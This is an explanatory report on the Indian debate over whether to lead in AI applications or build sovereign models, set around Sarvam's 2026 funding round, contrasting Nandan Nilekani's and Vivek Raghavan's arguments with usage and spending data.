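# Should India lead in using AI or build its own models? The debate around Sarvam's 2026 funding round

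## What is the disagreement, and how did Sarvam's raise bring it up?

Indian technologists have argued about India's role in artificial intelligence since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT services company Infosys, wants India to become the world's "use-case capital", the country that applies AI to everyday needs at the largest scale, whoever made the models. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that trains models for Indian languages, wants India to have its own models, computing power and talent. He calls this goal sovereign AI, meaning AI that no foreign government or company can withdraw.

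The argument returned to the news in mid-June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 15 June the magazine Business Today presented Nilekani's and Raghavan's views together in an article on technological sovereignty. The same day, Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) reported that the company had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million, with HCLTech, another Indian IT services company, as the largest investor. *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (Agarwal, 2026), published on 16 June, is an interview with Raghavan about the money and what India should do next.

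### What Business Today published

The debate and the raise coincided mostly by chance. The American order prompted the 15 June article, which appeared in the afternoon, about five hours before Business Today reported the raise, and does not mention the funding. The magazine did not interview Nilekani for it. One sentence in the article sums up advice he had been giving since at least 2024, that India should pursue uses of AI and leave large language models to the global technology companies.

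The quotations from Raghavan were not new either. He made the remarks for *The Sarvam Moment*, Business Today's March 2026 cover story, days after a large AI summit in New Delhi. He warned of "technological colonisation" and described AI as a series of layers from energy up to applications. The June article reprints both passages almost word for word, along with some of the magazine's own commentary on chips. So Raghavan was not responding to Nilekani or to the American order, which was still months away. Business Today connected his remarks to them and sided with him, writing "And he wasn't wrong" after the colonisation remark.

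The article also has two slips that a reader may meet again elsewhere. It attributes the order to a "US court", when in fact the Commerce Department issued it under export-control powers, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. And it gives the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme of AI subsidies, as ₹10,732 crore, which transposes two digits of the approved ₹10,372 crore. (A crore is ten million.)

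Raghavan responded to events in the 16 June interview, which does not mention Nilekani. He told Agarwal that "we can't rely on anybody else", that the United States and China were "way ahead", and that India had to invest more to catch up. He wanted compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs models), models and the infrastructure for running them to be located in India. He also asked policymakers and investors to back a handful of "national champions" with long-term capital, and planned to spend part of Sarvam's new money on hiring from abroad.

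Journalists, then, drew this contrast between two sets of statements, some of them made nearly two years apart. Other people did reply to Nilekani publicly. Manish Gupta, director of Google Research in India, "respectfully disagreed" with him in November 2024, and Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, followed in January 2025, as The Times of India (2025) reported.

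### Nilekani, Raghavan and Aadhaar

The two men whom the press casts as opponents share a great deal of history, mostly through Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that banks and government offices use to check who someone is. Nilekani was the founding chairman of the authority that runs it, according to Telecom Live's *Sarvam launches GenAI platform for India*. Srikanth Nadhamuni, Aadhaar's founding chief technology officer, puts enrolment at over 99 per cent of India's 1.4 billion people. He calls the system the country's first digital public infrastructure (DPI), a term for shared digital systems on which public bodies and private firms can build services. The other famous example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money between bank accounts by phone. Pramod Varma was chief architect of both systems, according to *Dr. Pramod Varma*, a profile by NPCI, the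 body that runs UPI.

Raghavan joined Aadhaar as a volunteer in 2010. He had a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon and had spent nearly two decades in chip-design software, where he founded two companies. NDTV's *India's Sarvam AI Is All The Rage* lists him as the project's chief biometric architect and a volunteer there for more than eleven years. He then became chief AI evangelist at the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that Inc42's *Nandan Nilekani Commits Second Grant To AI4Bharat* describes as Nilekani's own. Varma is EkStep's chief technology officer.

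Sarvam's other founder, Pratyush Kumar, is also its chief executive. He earned a doctorate in computer engineering in 2014, worked as a researcher at IBM and Microsoft, and taught at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. He also co-founded AI4Bharat, a group at IIT Madras that builds open-source speech and translation models for Indian languages.

Nilekani also funded AI4Bharat. In July 2022 he and his wife Rohini gave ₹36 crore for a Nilekani Centre there, and a second grant later brought the total to ₹70 crore, according to Inc42. When IIT Madras (2022) announced the centre, it listed Kumar as one of the team's three leaders and Raghavan as a mentor to the centre. Business Today's description of both founders as AI4Bharat "veterans" therefore fits Kumar better than Raghavan, but both were working on Indian-language AI with Nilekani's support a year before they founded Sarvam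 in August 2023.

Nilekani also spoke at the launch of Sarvam's first platform in August 2024, where he predicted that India would become the AI use-case capital of the world. The Hindu's *Frugal engineering can make AI cost-effective for India* reports that he recommended "much smaller, targeted" models over large frontier ones (the most capable at a given time). In the same speech, he said he was "very bullish" on Sarvam, which had shown that India could build models. The products on show included a language model with two billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India* (2024) says that Sarvam trained it from scratch, without starting from another developer's model.

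Their aims overlap as much as their careers do. Raghavan told Outlook Business in February 2026 that he would count Sarvam a success when every last citizen could get any service through a simple interface. In Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (2026), Kumar said he wanted AI to follow the template of Aadhaar and UPI and reach as many people as possible. By September he was predicting that India would lead in AI adoption and scale over the next decade (Business Standard, *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade*, 2026), a forecast Nilekani could also have made.

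They disagree about the lesson of Aadhaar, which Nilekani's opponents read as a case for building the foundation first. According to Outlook Business, Gupta pointed out that Nilekani himself had started with infrastructure and let the uses follow, and suggested that India do the same with AI. Raghavan, who worked on Aadhaar, told Business Today that foreign companies owned the standards for digital identity when the team began. He said the team built an indigenous system on open standards instead, and India has benefited from that choice ever since. The analogy is weakened by the fact that an identity system can be useful at home without being better than anyone else's, and its design can serve for decades, while a language model competes with stronger foreign ones within months of release.

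Both men also have a financial interest in the argument. Infosys sells AI services, adapting models for banks, insurers and other clients, so cheap, interchangeable models from abroad lower its costs. Sarvam sells models and the means to run them, and is an obvious candidate if the government funds national champions. Raghavan has asked for more than capital. In February 2026 he told Business Today that the state should be an early customer for Indian AI and should treat free foreign services as "dumping". Yet the two companies also do business with each other. Infosys (2024) announced small language models for banking and IT operations that it had built with Sarvam, and the chipmaker NVIDIA names Infosys among Sarvam's clients.

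### The AI stack and a question in Odia

Engineers use the word "stack" for the layers of technology that AI depends on. For example, a rice farmer in Odisha, on India's east coast, might ring an advice line and ask in Odia why his crop is turning yellow. The advice line is the application. Behind it, a platform passes the call through several models in turn. A speech-recognition model turns the Odia audio into text, a language model composes an answer, perhaps after checking local weather data, and a speech-synthesis model reads the answer out. The models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, which sit in a data centre that needs electricity. Running a finished model is called inference. Training, the expensive process that produces the model, would have taken place months earlier, quite possibly in California.

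Similar services already exist. MahaVISTAAR, the Maharashtra government's Marathi-language app, gives farming information to more than 15 million farmers, according to Peak XV's *Connecting the Dots*. Sarvam has offered Odia-speaking telephone agents since 2024, with prices starting at one rupee a minute. The company reports that its voice agents have collected data from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry.

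The table shows which layers each man wants India to own, based on Nilekani's remarks to The Hindu and The Times of India and Raghavan's remarks to Business Today.

| Layer | Its part in the farmer's call | Nilekani | Raghavan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and platforms | The advice line, and the software that links models and records | Build, and lead the world | Build |
| Small models | Recognise and speak Odia; answer routine questions | Build | Build |
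| Large models | Answer harder questions | Use other countries' models | Build, and catch up |
| Energy, data centres and chips | Run the models | Spend on compute, infrastructure and AI cloud | Build power and data centres; import chips for perhaps five years |

The two sides give opposite advice only in the row on large models, and even there the division is less clear in practice. One product at Sarvam's 2024 launch, a model that takes Indian speech as input and replies in text, was an extension of Llama, an American model. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, November 2026) discusses Sarvam's decision to offer customers open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. Several of these models came from China. A company can evidently build its own models and also resell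 other people's. In the same month, Raghavan was still warning that foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (*Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, Business Standard, 2026).

### Three questions that the debate runs together

The debate over whether India should use AI or build it involves at least three questions: whether India should train any models, whether it should try to build the most advanced ones, and where public money should go. A person can answer each independently, and much of the apparent disagreement between Nilekani and Raghavan disappears when the questions are considered separately.

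They agree that India should train models. Nilekani has repeatedly recommended small language models, and he has funded research on Indian-language models through AI4Bharat. Headlines tend to give him a position closer to that of K. Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, who thinks India doesn't need its own large language models, given their cost and complexity, according to Outlook Business.

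Raghavan and Nilekani differ most over whether India should chase the frontier. Sarvam intends to spend part of the new money on what it calls its "next frontier model", for coding, cybersecurity and agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions). Raghavan told Business Today in March that the leading companies were clearly ahead, having invested hundreds of billions of dollars while Sarvam had worked with about $25–30 million. He argues that a ranking taken today is the wrong test, because sovereignty matters over decades and a country that never starts will never have the skill. Nilekani judges a model by whether it does a particular job safely and cheaply, and by that standard a place at the frontier is worth little to India. The choice between these positions depends on how the technology develops. If small models remain good enough for most of what Indians need,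 India will lose almost nothing by following Nilekani's advice. If the most valuable uses come to require the strongest models, following it will leave India dependent on whoever supplies them.

Nilekani and Raghavan disagree less about public money than one might expect, since both would spend it on compute. Asked in December 2024 how India might use a hypothetical $50 billion, Nilekani named compute, infrastructure and AI cloud. He told The Times of India that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, were "not the best use of your money". Raghavan credits subsidised GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission with making Sarvam's models possible. He would also have the government provide long-term capital to a few chosen companies and buy what they make. Someone could consistently want an Indian frontier model and think that private investors should pay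 for it, which is roughly what HCLTech is doing with its $150 million.

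## Why does Nilekani want India to lead in uses of AI rather than in models?

Nilekani first made a forecast about how many Indians would use AI. A few months later, he turned it into advice about what India should leave to others, and he has since changed his reasons for that advice.

### What he has said since 2023

In December 2023, Nilekani and Tanuj Bhojwani, who headed the People+AI programme at the EkStep Foundation, predicted that India would have more daily users of AI than any other country by 2030. In their essay, which the IMF (2023) published in its magazine F&D, they gave their reasons as "India needs it, India is ready for it, and India will do it."

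The essay argues that India needs AI services because of language and literacy barriers. By its reading of the census, two Indians picked at random have only a 36 per cent chance of sharing a language, and roughly one in four Indians cannot read or write. A farmer who qualifies for a welfare payment may therefore need a middleman to fill in the form, who may be misinformed or corrupt. An AI service that listens and talks would let the farmer apply alone. According to the essay, India was ready for such services because it had cheap mobile data, Aadhaar and UPI. As a sign that India would act, the essay cites a government chatbot for PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays farmers. More than 500,000 people used the chatbot on its first day. The essay does not advise against training large models.

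Nilekani gave that advice at a People+AI event in Bengaluru in May 2024, along with the slogan that India would be the use-case capital of the world. He said India was "not in the arms race to build the next large-language model", according to BQ Prime's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World*. He thought Indian services would have to cost about one rupee per transaction. Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani* reports that he left large models to people with capital and to those who want to "pedal ships", presumably a mishearing of "peddle chips". Yet People+AI had just announced a consortium of 24 companies and organisations, including AMD and Oracle, to build a network of small data centres across India.

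Nilekani's best-known remark dates from October 2024, when he told a Meta summit in Bengaluru that India should not build "one more LLM" and should let "the big boys" in Silicon Valley do it. People usually leave out the rest of the remark, which appears in Business Today (2026). He went on to say that India would use the large models to create synthetic data and then build small language models quickly. Synthetic data is text that one model writes for training another. For example, a team could have a large model write thousands of questions and answers about rice diseases, ask agronomists to correct them, and train a small Odia model on the result. Nilekani was therefore describing a way to build models, using somebody else's large model as a tool. That tool can be an open-weight model, so the method doesn't tie India to one American supplier.

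In February 2026, on stage at the New Delhi summit with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Nilekani announced a coalition that would produce 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). A pathway is a kit for repeating a rollout that has worked elsewhere. It includes software, guardrails, data-sharing rules and a plan for getting institutions to work together. The coalition's members include Google, the Gates Foundation, the UN Development Programme and Anthropic, which received the American order four months later.

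Nilekani explained his reasoning most fully in March, at a dinner for foreign-policy officials during the Raisina Dialogue, an annual conference in New Delhi. "AI technology will be a commodity," he said, according to the transcript, *AI, India & the Speed of Light* (2026). He repeated the point in August at a forum of the National Council of Applied Economic Research. He said the West was concentrating on models, chips and data centres, but "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised" and value moves to applications (IANS, *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution*, 2026).

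In the August speech, Nilekani also showed a newer interest in jobs. He said large companies would probably become "net job losers" as they automated, and small firms would have to create new jobs (Mukherjee, *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI*, 2026). He returned to the subject in September, describing a small business with an AI agent working for it around the clock (IANS, *India should create millions of small businesses to "AI‑proof" jobs*, 2026).

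Nilekani's goals barely changed over these three years. He wanted AI for farming, health and schooling, in Indian languages, by voice, at very low cost. But his reason for not building large models changed. In 2024 he stressed that they cost billions, while by 2026 he was saying that they would be so plentiful that owning one would bring little advantage. These two reasons are harder to reconcile than he implies in his speeches.

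He has also said little about the American order of 12 June 2026. Critics recirculated his "big boys" remark within a day, one with the comment "Aged like milk". Eleven days after the order, Nilekani addressed Infosys shareholders without mentioning it (*The 45th Annual General Meeting*, 2026). The closest he came was saying that a client's data governance should not depend on "the convenience of any external platform or provider". In October he told the Bloomberg New Economy Forum that "you cannot bottle this technology", but IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) reports no reference to the order there either.

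Nilekani came closest to an answer three months before the event, when the moderator at the Raisina dinner asked how India could rely on AI when two powers controlled so much of the supply chain. He replied that even if somebody shut off one company, another would take its place. He repeated that view in October, and nothing in that remark suggests that the order changed his mind.

### The argument, step by step

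Put together, the speeches make an argument of five steps:

1. Training the strongest models costs billions of dollars, which American and Chinese companies are already spending.
2. With so many companies spending it, models will become a commodity, something a buyer can get from any of several suppliers at similar quality and price.
3. Value will then move to the applications that people use.
4. India is unusually well placed to build applications for very large populations, because it has the needs, the DPI and the languages.
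5. India should therefore put its limited money into data, small models, computing capacity and deployment.

Nilekani bases his claim about India's advantages on practical experience. He told the Raisina dinner that a farm-advice service for Maharashtra took nine months to build. The same approach took three months in Ethiopia, and then three weeks at Amul, a dairy cooperative with 2.6 million farmers. Making a chatbot work in Bhili, a tribal language of western and central India, also took three weeks. Some of this work uses an open collection of recorded speech in 22 Indian languages, which he said both Meta and Sarvam use. That dataset is perhaps the best example of what he wants India to pay for, since it improves every developer's models, whether foreign or Indian.

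Still, these figures measure how quickly a team can launch a service, not whether harvests improved or cows got healthier, and he gave no such results at the dinner. Rohini Nilekani, who works with him on these projects, told the same audience that small, carefully designed pilots always succeed as pilots and then fail at scale. She said their teams now design for large scale from the start, which is sensible but as yet unproven for AI.

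Aadhaar is also an imperfect guide to using AI. Nilekani said that "all it did was say John is John", which the system can check. A farmer who asks an AI system how much pesticide to spray may get a fluent but wrong answer, and nobody may notice until the crop fails. Nilekani accepted in February that AI raises extra problems of data and guardrails, which is partly why the pathways include more than software.

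Nilekani's claim that adoption is the bottleneck has better support. Amodei, whose company sells models, said at the summit that AI could have a much larger economic effect even if the technology stopped improving, because businesses are slow to adopt what already exists. Nilekani argues that one person with Claude may write code much faster, but that the gain shrinks in a team, further in a company and further still in a whole society, because people have to coordinate. If that's right, India would gain less in the next few years from another large model than from making better use of the models it already has access to.

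But even if AI spreads slowly, model companies could take most of the profit. The third step in the list therefore needs separate evidence, and it also depends heavily on the second.

Some people with no IT services company to protect have reached similar conclusions about policy. The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) treats building the whole stack at home as probably out of India's reach. It recommends open source, use cases and diffusion to make the country's technology resilient. New America's *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical* quotes a stronger view, that public funding of domestic models is a weak route to sovereignty and "increasingly unnecessary".

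The final step of Nilekani's argument is most persuasive as advice to a government. A ministry that subsidises GPUs for one company's large model has less to spend on speech data and farm services. Private investment doesn't involve the same trade-off. If HCLTech hadn't invested $150 million in Sarvam, it probably wouldn't have spent the money on a Bhili chatbot instead.

### Are models becoming a commodity?

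Nilekani's argument rests mostly on his view that no company or country can keep a lead in models for long. At Raisina, he counted five, perhaps six, American companies building frontier models and at least five in China. He said they overtake one another every few months and that the knowledge of how to build models is spreading fast. He also mentioned distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers, and said, "You can't stop that." He expected American limits on chip exports to delay China at most, since the Chinese company DeepSeek was about to release a model that ran on Huawei's chips.

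He also used Sarvam as an example, saying that the model it had just launched was what somebody else had built a year earlier. (The transcript gives its size as 100 million parameters, but the model, Sarvam 105B, has 105 billion.) This both praised Sarvam and played down its achievement, because if a small Indian company can reach last year's frontier, that frontier isn't worth much.

But even with ten suppliers, models are a commodity only if buyers can switch between them without much trouble. Infosys can, up to a point. Its chief executive, Salil Parekh, told shareholders that the company's Topaz Fabric platform works with any foundation model. He added that different models suit different industries and kinds of work, so Infosys doesn't treat them as identical.

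*The Wrong Scale*, a post on thompsongeorge.pages.dev by a product consultant replying to Nilekani's remarks at Raisina, makes the most detailed objection on this point. The consultant happily switches between Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code but thinks a country can't switch models the same way. A hospital network or a welfare department would have to retest every service, because a new model may refuse different requests, handle Marathi less well or make unfamiliar mistakes. The consultant also considers open-weight Chinese models a poor fallback for a country that has banned TikTok and distrusts Chinese hardware.

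Nilekani's best reply would draw on UPI, which works across banks because they follow a common protocol. Indian engineers could similarly design public AI services so that one model can replace another, and test every candidate model on a standard set of questions in each language. This would make switching easier, but it would still take work, because a payment either arrives or doesn't, while no protocol can make two models give a farmer the same advice. His comparison with electricity has the same weakness. As he says, nobody asks who generated the power, but that's because every generator on a grid supplies the same thing.

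The commodity claim is therefore more convincing for abilities that were new a year or two ago than for the newest ones. An advice line that must understand spoken Odia and look up the weather can run on any of several models, including small Indian ones, but a company that wants the strongest model available has few choices. After the June order, Business Today quoted a developer's social media complaint that projects due to run on Anthropic's Fable 5 would "come to a grinding halt". One post isn't much evidence, but if such models were a commodity, the developer could have switched to another one.

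A former Pentagon reporter at the Raisina dinner pressed him on this, saying that only a few companies could supply what American defence and intelligence agencies wanted, and that those agencies had considered Anthropic the best. Nilekani answered that if Anthropic refused to cooperate, the American government would find another supplier. It probably would, but it has five frontier developers under its jurisdiction, while India has none. That difference matters more to India than the number of suppliers worldwide.

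Nilekani's view that AI will be cheap is partly a forecast and partly a demand. ANI's *Cheaper AI inference and open architectures essential for mass adoption* (2026) reports that he told the February summit that mass adoption would require cheaper inference, and in March he said that AI should cost Indians rupees, not dollars. Competition among model makers should lower the price of any given level of ability. But the price of the best available model may not fall, and a service that starts to use agents may need many more tokens for each request. His premise is safest for a public service at one rupee a call, which needs only the cheapest model that does the job well enough.

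Evidence from Nilekani's own company, Infosys, gives less support to his argument about profits. Infosys told shareholders in June that AI services had reached about 5.5 per cent of revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly $1 billion a year, and were growing fast. It estimated that the market for such services would reach $300–400 billion by 2030. However, its total revenue grew by only 3.1 per cent in the year to March 2026, and it forecast growth of 1.5 to 3.5 per cent for the following year. Parekh acknowledged that AI was reducing some revenue by making the work more productive. By 1 June, Infosys shares had fallen by more than 28 per cent since the start of the year because investors were worried about automation tools from Anthropic and OpenAI (Business Today, 2026). In effect, investors were betting that value would move away from companies like Infosys.

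Investors may be wrong, and a large IT exporter is a poor proxy for a company that makes an app for dairy farmers. But the example does show that Nilekani uses "value" to mean revenue when he talks to shareholders and public benefit when he talks about farmers. The best comparison for public benefit is UPI, which is free to use. India could benefit greatly from cheap AI while American companies kept most of the profit. Many people would accept that, but it is less than what was promised in the August speech.

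Nilekani himself told an Asia Society event in August 2025 that AI would bring "a concentration of wealth and power" and that "we can't fight that", according to Business Today's *AI's power imbalance* (2025). Sellers of commodities don't usually become that powerful. He may have been thinking of whoever owns the chips and data centres, or of the companies that adopt AI first, but the remark is hard to reconcile with what he said at Raisina seven months later.

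The premise would fail if the leading company could use its models to build better ones faster than rivals could copy them. A NATO policy planner raised a version of this at the dinner, asking about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Nilekani dismissed the idea of a decisive winner as a story for raising capital. He said the lead would keep passing from company to company, and perhaps all five would reach AGI. Distillation and the spread of know-how explain how rivals have kept up so far, but they don't guarantee that rivals always will.

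### What his critics reply

Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity disputed the first step of Nilekani's argument, which concerns cost. He said India was repeating a mistake he had made at Perplexity by assuming that training models had to be ruinously expensive. He pointed to DeepSeek, and to India's space agency, which has reached major milestones on small budgets. According to Outlook Business, he wanted India to train models and build applications at the same time.

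Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* makes the technical case. Its writers are Naveen Ashish, guest faculty in computer science at Berkeley, and Jaijit Bhattacharya, who heads a digital-policy think tank. They list methods that reduce the computing power a good model needs:

- With pruning, developers remove the parts of a trained model that contribute least.
- With distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one.
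- With quantised low-rank adaptation, they compress an existing model and adjust only a small set of numbers to suit a new task.
- With sparse attention, a model compares each word only with the most relevant others instead of with every word in the text.

The first three methods start from a large model that has already been trained. They are close to what Nilekani proposed in October 2024, so they support his plan at least as well as theirs. Sparse attention does make training from scratch cheaper, but the leading companies can use it too, so it wouldn't bring India any closer to them.

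Ashish and Bhattacharya also argue that imported models will always miss the nuances of Indian languages. "Always" looks too strong, since Amodei said in February that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had improved in ten Indic languages. But he admitted that models still do poorly in the less common ones, and ten is under half of India's 22 official languages. N.R. Narayana Murthy, another Infosys co-founder, draws the opposite lesson from the shortage of data in Indian languages. He doubts that large Indian-language models will be much use until somebody builds extensive databases in those languages, which both sides would presumably pay for.

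The argument over cost shows a tension between Nilekani's older reason and his newer one. If Srinivas is right that good models are cheap to train, more companies will train them, and they will become a commodity sooner. If only a few giants can afford to train them, those giants may be able to keep prices high. Nilekani can keep both claims by saying that it costs billions to build a model first and far less to build a similar one a year later. His comment about Sarvam suggests he believes this. But then India can afford a model that is a year behind, and "one more LLM" would at worst be redundant. A redundant model might still be worth having if engineers learned from building it, or if foreign suppliers cut off India's access to theirs.

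*The Wrong Scale* argues that engineers go where a country's leaders tell them the future is. If Nilekani tells them that models are commodities, the best will go into integration and services, and few will learn to design training runs or judge a new model. Meanwhile, ministries will write contracts around foreign systems and their staff will get used to them. By the time India decides it wants its own models, it will have fewer people who can build them and a wider gap to close.

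In reply, Nilekani could say that engineers also learn by building small models. To train one from scratch, they have to collect and clean data, choose how to split Indian scripts into tokens and find out why a run has failed. He has funded some of that learning himself, through AI4Bharat. But building a small model doesn't show engineers how to keep thousands of GPUs working together for weeks, and they probably learn that only by doing it. Nilekani can't easily deny this, because his own figures, a fall from nine months to three weeks, show people getting better at farm services by repeating the work. There's no obvious reason why the same shouldn't be true of large models.

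Nilekani has a stronger answer to critics who say that he built the foundation first with Aadhaar. At Raisina he said that the team "didn't start by saying we want to create some sovereign stuff". They wanted to give documents to people who had none and to stop the theft of welfare money, and strategic independence was a by-product. On that account, Aadhaar was itself a use case. But the team still built the foundation in India, which is what his critics care about.

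The last criticism is that Nilekani has an interest in telling India to concentrate on services because he chairs a services company. His case to shareholders and his advice to the country both rely on the premise that the money lies in fitting models into the systems organisations already run. His interest is a reason to check that premise more carefully, but it doesn't make the premise wrong. The same caution applies to Vinod Khosla, the American venture capitalist who asked why any sizeable country would bet its security on foreign AI and said in the same statement that he had invested in Sarvam.

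IT services companies have also made different choices about investing in AI models. At the June meeting a shareholder asked whether Infosys would buy into an AI company, as HCLTech had with Sarvam. The chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, replied that Infosys preferred small acquisitions that filled gaps in its services, and that it planned to return about 85 per cent of its free cash flow to shareholders. HCLTech sells much the same services and faces much the same threat from automation, but it invested in Sarvam, which builds models. It spent the equivalent of about 4 per cent of Infosys's free cash flow, which was $3.7 billion in the year to March 2026.

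## How widely is AI used in India, and who earns from it?

India has one of the world's largest populations of AI users, and by some estimates the largest. Most of them pay nothing, and the apps they use most are American.

### Monthly users

ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, up from 297 million in December, according to estimates by the market-research firm Sensor Tower reported in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). The article also reports 229 million users for Google's Gemini and 72.3 million for Anthropic's Claude, more than five times Claude's December figure. ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide, according to *ChatGPT's dominance is fading* (Business Today, 2026), so roughly three in ten were in India.

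A monthly user is anyone who opened the service at least once in the month, so a student who asks for one birthday poem counts the same as a programmer who works with the chatbot all day. Many people use more than one chatbot, so adding the three figures would count them more than once.

Nilekani predicted in 2023 that India would have the most daily users by 2030, so daily figures are more relevant to his prediction than monthly ones. On 8 December 2025, ChatGPT had about 73 million daily users in India and Gemini 17 million, according to The Week's *ChatGPT vs Perplexity AI vs Google Gemini* (2025). If Sensor Tower counted daily and monthly users the same way, about a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it on a given day.

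The monthly figures may also be too high. Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026) puts ChatGPT's total downloads in India since its launch at just over 358 million. That total includes people who deleted the app or downloaded it again on a new phone. If all 330 million monthly users were on the app, almost nobody who downloaded it could have stopped using it, so the monthly count presumably includes many people who use the website.

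Claude's monthly users rose by 59 million between December and May, but Indians downloaded the app only 8.5 million times between April and June. Either the website brought in most of the new users, or one of the estimates is wrong.

### Use per head

Microsoft publishes the best comparison between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) in a given period. It starts with anonymised records from its own software and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population. These are some of the results in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which covers 147 economies:

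| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 1 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 16 |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 21 |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 26.5% | 34 |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% | 58 |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | 63 |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 69 |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% | 77 |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | – |

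India was therefore just below the world average. Since the first half of 2025 it had nearly caught up with that average but had fallen further behind the United States, with the gap growing from 12.1 to 13.7 percentage points. By the second quarter of 2026 the adoption rate was 18.8 per cent worldwide and 33.0 per cent in the United States, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

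India has roughly a billion people of working age, so 17.6 per cent is about 175 million users. That's about half of Sensor Tower's figure for ChatGPT alone, and the difference in age range can't explain a gap that large. Sensor Tower may be counting some people more than once, for example on a phone and a laptop. Microsoft may be missing people who only use a phone, because it has to infer much of their behaviour from records of its own products. The true number of users may well lie between the two. Microsoft's figures are still the better guide to India's rank, because Microsoft uses the same method in every country.

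The same calculation gives about 70 million users in the United States and about 160 million in China, so India would already have more AI users than any other country. But its lead over China is small, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, so China could easily have more users than India.

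Microsoft thinks that better performance in local languages explains much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia. It links the jump in South Korea partly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. If that's right, models that handle Indian languages well should also raise use in India. The Korean example suggests that these models could come from abroad, which supports Nilekani's case. However, the main language test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, of which only Hindi and Bengali are Indian, so a model could score higher on it without getting better at other Indian languages, such as Odia.

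Besides the language barrier, about a third of people across the Global South have no internet access, and fewer than half have basic digital skills. A voice service that works on an ordinary phone call could get around both problems, but a better chatbot app wouldn't.

### What Indians spend on AI apps

India accounted for 16 per cent of the world's 3.8 billion downloads of generative AI apps in 2025, up from 10 per cent in 2023, but for less than 1 per cent of the money spent inside those apps, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). On average, a download in India generated less than 6 per cent of the in-app spending of a download elsewhere.

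Free offers explain part of the gap. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have competed to give their services away in India, which The Week names as one of the main reasons for the surge in use. In July 2025 Perplexity offered a free year of its $200 Pro plan to all 360 million customers of the mobile operator Airtel. Its downloads in India later fell sharply while its revenue there rose, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). But Dhruvaraj puts spending in the Perplexity app at only ₹5.8 crore for April to June 2026, or about 16 paise for each eligible Airtel customer. The first free years were not due to run out until July, so later quarters will better show whether people will pay.

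In the same quarter, Indians spent about ₹112.8 crore in the ChatGPT app, ₹62.2 crore in Claude and ₹20.4 crore in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. With Perplexity, the total for the four apps was about ₹201 crore, a little over $20 million.

Business Standard reports that Indians spent $345 million in apps of all kinds that quarter, after more than $300 million in the first quarter. The four chatbots therefore took about 6 per cent of the total. That small share may grow. Spending in apps other than games grew by more than 50 per cent in a year, and spending in Claude grew nearly nineteenfold.

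The published figures also give a rough idea of how much each user spends:

1. ChatGPT's ₹112.8 crore is ₹1,128 million.
2. Divided among 330 million monthly users, that comes to about ₹3.4 each for the quarter.
3. Divided by three, it is about ₹1.1 a month.

The average Indian user spends about as much on ChatGPT in a month as Nilekani thought a single AI transaction should cost. Most users pay nothing and a few subscribe. In July the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were introducing packages for India at $2 to $5. If every paying customer spent $2 a month, ChatGPT would have about two million of them, or 0.6 per cent of its monthly users. At $5 a month, the share would be about 0.25 per cent.

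The same calculation for Claude gives ₹8.6 per user for the quarter, two and a half times the figure for ChatGPT. Claude has about a fifth as many users in India as ChatGPT but takes in more than half as much money. Perhaps more of its users are programmers who need it for work, though the figures don't show who is paying.

These sums leave out subscriptions bought on a website and the fees companies pay to connect their own software to a model. They also use Sensor Tower's user numbers, which may be too high. If Microsoft's lower estimate is more accurate, spending per user would be about twice as large, which is still very little.

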